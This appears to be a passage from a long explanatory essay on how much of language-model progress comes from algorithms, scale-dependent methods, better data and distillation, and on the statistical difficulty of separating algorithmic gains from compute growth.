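Every row has the same transformer with a different compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the target loss falls. The modern transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the loss floor of 1.9, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. At the compute budgets typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, they estimate its gain at about 77-fold.

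Most other changes did not affect the slope much. Transformers trained with AdamW improved with compute at about the same rate as those trained with the older optimizer. Modern and old-fashioned transformers also improved at about the same rate, and Gundlach and colleagues simplify by treating the gain between those two as constant. If the small difference between the two slopes, 0.089 and 0.093, is real and persists, the modern version's advantage would roughly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

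### The Chinchilla correction

Another improvement that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and training data, not from a new architecture. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, the DeepMind team behind the most widely used scaling law found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice mainly to the small models Kaplan's team tested and to some details of how the team counted parameters and set up training.

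Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the 2020 advice on balancing model size and training data wasted, assuming DeepMind's law is correct. With 10²² FLOP, following the 2020 advice means training a model of about 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.23. Following DeepMind's law means training about 5 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.14. The difference in loss is small, but DeepMind's balance could have reached 2.23 with 3.4 times less compute.

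Their formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The 2020 advice was nearly right for runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP and wasted much compute only at larger budgets. The calculation also assumes developers followed that advice until they heard about Chinchilla, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which recipe they used.

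### Accounting for a factor of 3,360

For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the pieces multiply as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total, and both yield larger gains at larger compute budgets. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. It is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from better data, tokenizers, many small innovations they did not test, or errors in their exponents.

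Small training runs gained far less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over ten years, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. By these estimates, the companies with the largest budgets got most of the benefit from better algorithms.

The factor of 2 for mixture of experts may be too low, which would strengthen the case. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, mixture of experts is a third scale-dependent change.

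### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and only increases its training compute, by 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. If it uses 10²⁰ FLOP in the first year, it uses about 2.8 × 10²² four years later. By the formula above, the transformer's gain over an LSTM rises from about 280 to about 1,800 in that time, or about 60% a year, even though the company's algorithm has not changed.

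Gundlach and colleagues compare mixture-of-experts transformers with both LSTMs and ordinary transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year as compute budgets grow. They remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Both measurements are correct, so a forecast based on the 63% rate could hold for every future comparison with LSTMs without any improvement over the models people use today.

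This is also why Gundlach and colleagues doubt the usual reading of Ho and colleagues' halving time. Compute budgets rose over time, so a formula that ties progress to the calendar year may attribute to new ideas the gains that one old idea yields as budgets grow.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* was unsure that Ho and colleagues' method would mistake the effect of more compute for algorithmic progress. After 2018, their data include many models of different sizes from each year. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the formula should show no algorithmic progress. This objection is fair in principle, but the commenter also noted that compute and time are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. In practice, the data may not separate the two well.

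### What the field has added since the transformer

If the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gains, the field's other work on core methods since 2018 should add little. Byrnes estimates that this work had probably produced less than a 10-fold gain by early 2026, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture of experts, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps another 2 to changes they left out. The upper figures multiply to 9 (3 × 1.5 × 2).

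The estimate covers only what Byrnes counts as the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and the optimizer. He puts better data, post-training, tuning to particular hardware, and methods that let a model work with very long texts in separate categories. He considers the long-text methods very important but does not know how to quantify them.

Byrnes had first guessed 3- to 5-fold and raised the figure after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited one of them, an optimizer called Muon, with a factor of about 2. Gundlach replied that his team knew of such methods but that their paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023. The paper therefore gives little evidence of how fast core methods have improved since then, and Byrnes's figure for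 those years is an outsider's guess.

### How far the LSTM curve has to stretch

The main weakness of the 3,360 figure is that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used much less compute than the budgets they apply the results to. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho pointed out that an earlier version of the paper used LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ FLOP to infer gains at 10²³ FLOP, which he called "heroically extrapolating".

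The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. Calculating a gain of about 1,300 for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP requires knowing the budget at which an LSTM would match it. On the fitted curve, that budget is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run by Gundlach and colleagues. Even the factor of 29 from the small experiments needs some extrapolation, because on the same curve an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that level of loss, several times more than the largest run.

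Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's is 25% wider or narrower, while the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay as measured. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860. The published total has also changed. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference gives 6,930 for the same years, about twice the current figure. The share from scale-dependent changes is more stable. It is close to 90% in both versions, and these changes still make up most of the total across the tested range.

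An unfair comparison could also have made the LSTM's slope too shallow. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They used single-layer LSTMs after finding that two layers did worse at these sizes, but they concede that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, people long thought stochastic gradient descent was clearly worse than Adam (the forerunner of AdamW) for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings at which the two perform almost equally well.

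The closeness of 3,360 to 22,000 is weak evidence for the accounting, since Ho and colleagues' interval spans about five powers of ten. The difference in slopes is better supported because it shows up within the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. Other studies they cite found that changes in architecture or optimizer rarely affect the slope. Gundlach and colleagues' own results agree, except for the transformer, so their case depends heavily on one unusual invention.

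### What the experiments leave out

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Loss is hard to compare across datasets because some text is easier to predict. They estimated a gain of up to 3-fold from better data, but left it out of the 3,360-fold total because they considered it too uncertain. One study they cite claims a 10-fold gain for a single carefully filtered dataset. If better data also changes the slope, as some theoretical work suggests, part of the gain that appears to come from scale could come from better text.

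They also left out post-training, including the training that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute, although such models cost much more to run. They trained their networks on passages of only 128 tokens, so their results do not measure how well each kind of network uses a long text.

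Ho accepts part of the argument, although it undercuts his own earlier work. His best guess is that overall software progress is about 10-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ about a million-fold in efficiency, which he finds hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are. He thinks scale-dependent methods help explain the discrepancy, and that the paper "lends quite a bit of weight" to this explanation.

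Ho does not think they explain everything. The version of the paper he read implied a gain of 2.23-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, far below his own guess. He also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A method whose advantage grows with the budget gives nothing extra when the budget stays the same, so something else must have caused the improvement, and he thinks it was probably better data. This is a serious problem for extending the compute explanation from 2012–2023 to the years since.

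### Whether algorithms would keep improving on a fixed budget

If most gains came from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute, a halt in the growth of compute would slow algorithmic progress. Existing methods would stop becoming more valuable, which follows directly from the curves. Researchers might also find fewer new methods, depending on whether they need a lot of compute to discover good ones or only to benefit from them.

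In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted innovations into two groups. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large amounts of compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, until the amount of compute is large. Based on published results, they classed the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention (in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of doing the transformer's calculations on a chip) as compute-independent.

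They estimate that the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50, based on the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, 23 times as much as the smaller transformer, which took 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The upper figure comes from comparing the larger transformer, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹. That system was an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. Ensembles use a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy, so 50 probably overstates the transformer's improvement.

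Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models of the GPT-2 type at two sizes. Together, the compute-independent methods gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. They expected this pattern, but they did not test any model large enough to show the large gains that define compute-dependent methods. The figure of 3.5 also includes FlashAttention, which saves time but, as Gundlach and colleagues note, does not reduce the number of operations, so the gain in FLOP is probably smaller.

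Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, drew a bolder conclusion for a general audience. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he wrote that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He acknowledged that his team had classified methods partly from the literature because they could not test each one at many scales. The 99% is best taken as a rough impression, since it depends on how methods are grouped and how much gain is credited to the transformer.

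The Chinchilla correction is the clearest example of a discovery that needed a lot of compute. If nobody had trained a model with more than 10²⁰ FLOP, the correction would have been worth a factor of about 1.2, and few people would have looked for it. Byrnes adds that finding the error took a series of very large training runs. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

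Other methods began in small experiments, and researchers saw their full value only later. One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which cuts the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, where its benefits were not obvious because memory was not a serious constraint. It became important once models grew. On a fixed budget, researchers might still have thought of it, but they would have had little reason to use it.

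Tom Davidson, who helped develop the compute-equivalent gain measure, doubts that researchers need large runs to find good methods. He argues that they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are now fewer training runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years ago. If Josephson is right, freezing the largest training runs would slow discovery less than freezing the total supply of chips, because laboratories could still run these mid-sized experiments.

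The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that a company can make progress with fewer chips than its rivals, but it is weaker evidence that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Under American export controls, it trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two models also differed in training data. DeepSeek's budget was still very large by historical standards, and Sanderson and colleagues class mixture of experts, one of its main techniques, as compute-dependent.

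Forethought used an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate how much of past progress would have happened on a fixed compute budget. That version gave a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with growing budgets, a doubling about every 7 months. With the budget held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain falls to 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the transformer. Without another invention of that size, progress on a fixed budget would be much slower still.

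Forethought also gives a reason to expect more future progress than this suggests. If each new range of budgets makes new methods worthwhile, we can infer little about how many good methods are available at 10²⁷ FLOP from how many are available at 10¹⁸. If compute stopped growing at a high level, researchers might still have many unexplored methods to try.

The historical record also has a selection problem. Researchers chose their projects while compute budgets were growing fast, and a laboratory that expects ten times as much compute in two years has good reason to prefer methods that work well at that scale. With a fixed budget, the same people would have looked harder for savings at that budget. The modest 1.33-fold gain from the newer transformer parts is a poor guide to what a determined search for savings would have found, because developers did not adopt those parts only to save operations.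 According to Gundlach and colleagues, some of them mainly make training more stable.

How much of the gains depended on growing compute matters most to people who ask whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat that past dependence as evidence against such an acceleration. They cite Gundlach and colleagues for rates of algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. But their own rough calculation uses Ho and colleagues' rate of about threefold a year and treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute. They acknowledge that this equivalence can fail if algorithms improve faster at larger scales, and they ask AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several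 scales so that the difference can be measured.

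## The case that better data explains most of the gains

Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all AI progress that doesn't come from growth in compute. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this progress comes from better training data. He relies mostly on experience in the field and admits that, without detailed evidence, his case is "theoretically just vibes". Other researchers have since run a version of the experiment he proposed, and the results partly support him.

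### From raw web pages to practice questions

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly web pages, some of which happened to contain mathematics or code. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic data (text that other models generate), such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

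Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Millidge's example of gains at a fixed model size and compute budget is Phi, Microsoft's series of small models trained largely on filtered and synthetic text.

He suspects that people overlook data and credit the whole improvement to scale or clever research because nobody releases a model that would show the effect of data. He thinks a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset, somehow expanded to the necessary length, would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark.

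Millidge also cites how much AI laboratories spend on data. When he wrote, Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from these laboratories. This spending shows that the laboratories expect a lot from better data, but it doesn't measure how much their models improve as a result. He says the core methods hardly changed from 2022 to 2024, but that reinforcement learning, new kinds of attention and the Muon optimizer have begun to matter more.

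### How better data saves compute

Training on a token takes the same amount of computation whether it comes from a physics textbook or an advertisement, so filtering out useless text saves compute. Developers typically use a program to score each page for quality and keep only the pages that score well.

Data mixing changes the proportions of different sources in the training data. If developers raise the share of mathematics from 2% to 20%, the model trains on ten times as much mathematics for the same compute, and on less of everything else. The effect may be large. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had drawn 27% of its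 training text from 2.1 terabytes of books, while the dataset for the other two families contained only about a twentieth as much book text. Neither had an experiment that could show whether methods or data explained the result.

Synthetic data helps when good text on a subject is scarce. A language model can explain one fact in many ways or write thousands of exercises with worked answers, so a new model does not have to train on the same few pages repeatedly. According to the same reader, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had a language model rephrase texts on mathematics and general knowledge, which worked better than repeating the originals.

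Expert-written data matters most in post-training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt at a task. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all the compute goes into failures. If training on expert solutions first raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs a thousandth as many attempts per success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stresses this dependence on expert data in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026. He describes lawyers drafting realistic merger documents and consultants writing sample market research, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. He also regards reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, since it uses compute to find good attempts and then trains the model on them.

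In distillation, the larger model (the teacher) can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, so the smaller model (the student) learns more from each example than it would from the correct token alone.

### DistilBERT and the cost of the teacher

DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example of distillation. Anson Ho reports in an essay for Epoch AI that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT, according to the essay, which looks like a 33-fold saving.

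The saving from distillation depends on how the teacher's compute is counted. If training BERT, the teacher, takes 100 units of compute, DistilBERT takes 3 for a developer who already has BERT and 103 for one who has neither model. If ten students share one teacher, the total is 130 units, or 13 per student. An estimate of training efficiency should include the teacher's compute or be labelled as excluding it. Leaving it out makes software progress look faster than it is, as Ho notes. The same problem arises with synthetic data when a larger model writes it.

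The 33-fold figure also compares models with slightly different scores. BERT may have reached 97% of its final score well before its training ended, in which case the saving at an equal score would be smaller.

Ho thinks most software progress comes from better data, and he considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. His doubts come from estimates that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data but still found extremely fast progress.

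### Copying a rival through its public interface

Patel offers an indirect argument for the importance of data. Epoch AI had reported that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel notes that anyone can send questions to a closed model through its public interface and train on the answers, but nobody can learn its architecture or training settings that way. If those drove most of the progress, he argues, open models would have a harder time catching up.

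Copying a frontier model may also be cheap. In his notes *What I learned this week*, Patel supposes that a trillion tokens of output would capture most of what such a model can do. Those tokens would cost $25 million at $25 per million, though he says he has no idea whether a trillion is the right number.

The fact that rivals can quickly copy leading models is weak evidence for the importance of data. A model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its architecture and optimizer. A rival that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of the developer's methods without learning what they were. Copying would therefore be easy whether the leader got ahead through better data, better methods or more compute.

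Methods also spread in other ways. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 published long lists of their techniques, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese laboratories have been catching up. Testing Patel's inference would require comparing followers that trained on a rival's answers with similar followers that did not.

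### Experiments that change only the data

Millidge proposed a more direct test: train an old and a new recipe on an old and a new dataset, all with the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models using combinations of them, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered. Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

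| Improvement, 2019–2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 66% |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 34% |
| Both multiplied | about 44 | 1.88 | 100% |

Multiplying the gains from data and recipe is reasonable here because neither depended much on the other. A model that added separate effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

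This is the best evidence for Millidge's view, but it leaves out the changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment does not cover the switch from LSTMs. It also uses too little compute for the Chinchilla correction to matter, and OLMo 2 does not use mixture of experts. The result is compatible with Gundlach's, since both find that the other changes to the transformer save fairly modest amounts of compute. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens if researchers tune every model carefully.

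Patel and Han also caution against judging model research only by the compute it saves. Much of that research made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits.

The advantage of filtered data may shrink as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares the loss of models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss, but only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. With a 15-million-parameter model, it showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens. Patel and Han suggest two reasons why filtering should help small models most. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk text, and a long training run on a heavily filtered dataset has to repeat the same text many times. If they are right, the 12-fold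 gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP would overstate how much the same filtering helps a frontier model.

Evidence from larger runs is mixed. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, gave researchers a common pool of web text and fixed training recipes so that only the choice of data would differ. Its developers claim a 10-fold gain for their best dataset, which is the figure Gundlach and colleagues cite. Most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of 3 of one another, in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The 10-fold gain may therefore reflect one unusually good dataset more than the usual difference between datasets.

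*TBDFiltering* (2026) describes another controlled test, using models of several sizes with Google's Gemma 3 design. Each was trained on 172 billion tokens, either chosen at random from three web datasets or selected by a new filter. The filter significantly improved results on eight common tasks. It also did better than a filter based on FineWeb-Edu, a well-known collection of educational web pages, but this comparison is inconclusive because the two filters used different language models to judge the pages.

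### Loss and task scores give different answers

Patel and Han used benchmarks rather than loss because a model's loss depends partly on how closely the test text resembles its training data. Millidge expects Llama 2 to be better than Qwen3 at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008 and internet spam. That skill is useless, but it would lower Llama 2's loss on raw web text.

Better data can explain only a limited part of the older measurements. Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months is based on perplexity on fixed collections of text. Byrnes argues that better training data improves perplexity only slightly, though it improves benchmark scores a great deal. Most of the progress in Ho and colleagues' formula does come from its data term, as Millidge's view would predict, but that split is unreliable.

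Recent disclosures show how far the two measures can diverge. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed set of held-out data. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer compared such losses with an index that combines many benchmark results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists these figures from the comparison:

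| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 have higher capability scores. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Expert solutions and practice tasks could therefore account for much of the rise from 127 to 149 without affecting the loss. Better reinforcement-learning methods, or more compute for reinforcement learning, could also account for it, and we can't tell from these figures how much each of the three contributed.

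Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because if developers choose data for its resemblance to a test, the score can rise without much improvement on anything else. Millidge compares this to coaching a child for an exam, and he accepts that recent datasets target the abilities that benchmarks measure. The risk also applies to Patel and Han's result, since a filter that favours educational pages should help particularly with multiple-choice questions about school subjects.

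The measured difference between datasets also depends on the test suite. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, an informal analysis, compared models with 1 billion parameters trained on two data mixes. Their scores differed much less on the OLMES tasks than scores for similar mixes had on DataComp-LM's own tests.

Ho thinks that training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. A gain on targeted tasks is also a real gain if people want those tasks done, but it is misleading as a measure of general ability. Researchers could check whether newer datasets improve general ability by training models on old and new datasets, then testing them on tasks written after the datasets were built.

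### When making data counts as an algorithm

Some readers of Byrnes's essay objected to separating data from algorithms at all. One noted that a program, not people, had filtered FineWeb-Edu. Another gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, so all of its training data came from its own algorithm. The same reader argued that practice tasks for reinforcement learning would be useless without reinforcement learning, and that it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused more of the gain.

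The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends considerably on whether better data counts as part of it. In Patel and Han's experiment, the rate is 1.24-fold a year if only changes to the model recipe count, and 1.88-fold if every improvement in data counts too. If better filters count but additional raw text does not, the rate lies somewhere between the two, because the newer datasets also drew on much larger collections of web pages.

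Counting data separately is more useful for forecasting because different kinds of data have different costs. Once someone publishes a good filter, others can reuse it cheaply, as they can a better optimizer, but developers must pay for new expert-written solutions for each new skill. Filtering can also improve a fixed collection of web text only so far. Patel and Han warn that pretraining progress could stall if synthetic data cannot extend that supply, a question their experiment did not address.

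## Why algorithms and compute are hard to tell apart

To separate the effects of algorithms and compute, researchers need to know how well an old method would perform with a modern compute budget. Hardly anyone trains such a model, because it would cost as much as a good one and perform worse. Researchers usually use statistics to estimate the missing results from models that developers have released. This can introduce errors that make algorithmic progress look too fast or too slow, and others that only make the estimate less certain.

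### Compute and date rise together

Imagine a company that releases one model a year and trains each with ten times as much compute as the last.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10²⁰ | 20 |
| 2020 | 10²¹ | 30 |
| 2021 | 10²² | 40 |
| 2022 | 10²³ | 50 |

Suppose the score rises by k points for every tenfold increase in compute and by g points for every year of better methods. Each new model uses ten times as much compute as the last, has one more year of better methods, and scores 10 points higher, so k + g = 10. We can learn only this sum from the scores, so all of the following explanations fit them perfectly.

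| k | g | A year of better methods is worth this much more compute, 10^(g/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 (no progress) |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 5 | 10 times |
| 2 | 8 | 10,000 times |

Better statistics could not choose between these rows, and neither could more models on the same trend. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

A model away from the trend helps separate the two effects. Suppose a university trains one in 2022 with only 10²¹ FLOP, and it scores 36. It beats the 2020 model by 6 points with the same compute, so g is 3, k is 7, and a year of better methods is worth 10^(3/7), or 2.7 times the compute. But this estimate depends on a single score. If the model had scored 33, the rate would be 1.5 times a year, and if it had scored 39, the rate would be 6.6 times a year.

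Real data are less extreme, but Ho and colleagues list this correlation among the limitations of their 2024 study of language models. When they fitted their formula only to models that were not transformers, about half their data, the central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that fitting a formula lets researchers avoid choosing one target score, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

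More models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help separate the two effects, but they may not give a fair comparison. One participant in the online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's image study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, points out that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. Few people work hard to make new methods perform well with little compute, so small recent models may perform worse than they could have, which would make compute look more important than it is.

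Collinearity alone makes an estimate less certain without biasing it. But if researchers estimate the effect of compute while ignoring the date, they overestimate it, because they credit compute with gains that came from better methods. In the invented data, fitting a line to score and compute alone gives k = 10, which attributes all the improvement to compute even if the true value of k is 5.

Ho, Denain and colleagues saw this in real data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They described each model's capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where b is the quality of its methods and data. A single line through all their models gave k = 0.22 and algorithmic progress of about 2.7-fold a year. They then estimated k separately within three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models in each generation share a training recipe and differ in size, so better methods can't explain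 the differences between them. This gave an average k of 0.168 and progress of about 6-fold a year.

The second approach avoids collinearity but uses only four models per generation. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and 4-fold progress, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

### Laboratories differ in the same year

Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that, taken literally, this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than its competitor xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. Such differences matter more if they are related to how much compute and data each laboratory uses. They probably are, because laboratories can see how good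 their methods are in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train.

Whitfill works through the case of training data, where β measures how much the loss falls as data increases and q is the yearly growth in effective data. The regression's estimate of q is the yearly fall in loss with the amount of data held fixed, divided by β, so if the estimate of β is too high, the estimate of q will be too low, and vice versa.

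Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because the same engineers are good at both. Their low losses come partly from their methods, but the regression attributes them to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. The opposite error occurs if laboratories with better methods use less data. For example, if Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with a modest dataset, and Anthropic only wants to have the leading model, it has no reason to use more data. The regression then underestimates β and overestimates the rate of progress. DeepSeek may be a real example, since its limited access to chips gave it a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

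Whitfill does not know which effect is stronger, so he simulated both. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, set true progress at 45% a year, and gave each model a random advantage or disadvantage in its methods. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between better methods and larger datasets was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

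His most striking claim is that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine. In experiments that kept the algorithm fixed, researchers estimated β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 and changing nothing else divides q by about nine. A growth rate nine times slower would stretch the halving time from 8.4 months to a little over six years, and yearly progress would fall from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of about 1.12, or 12% a year.

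Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues note that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. DeepMind's scaling law and OpenAI's flatter one from 2020 have similar slopes over much of that range, so this dataset can't easily distinguish the two laws.

The two values also describe different quantities. The experimental figure of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no term for irreducible loss, so their 0.04 applies to the whole loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms. Correcting for this would raise the yearly improvement as well as β, so q might change by much less than a factor of nine. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version with irreducible loss and got a halving time of 8.8 months,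 but their estimate of the irreducible loss was about zero for their main text collection, so this version barely tests the effect of the correction.

Whitfill's argument that this bias exists is therefore stronger than his estimate of its size. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that the critique is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the paper's code, which made little difference to the results. With updated data, the paper's 95% confidence interval is now 1.5- to 64-fold a year, much wider than the original.

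### Joint effects have no unique shares

Even with perfect measurements, dividing the credit between algorithms and compute can require an arbitrary choice. Suppose a better algorithm alone raises a test score by 1 point, more compute alone raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 9. Four of the nine points appear only when both are present, and whichever improvement is counted second gets credit for them.

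| Order of counting | Credit to the algorithm | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 1 | 8 |
| Compute first | 5 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 6 |

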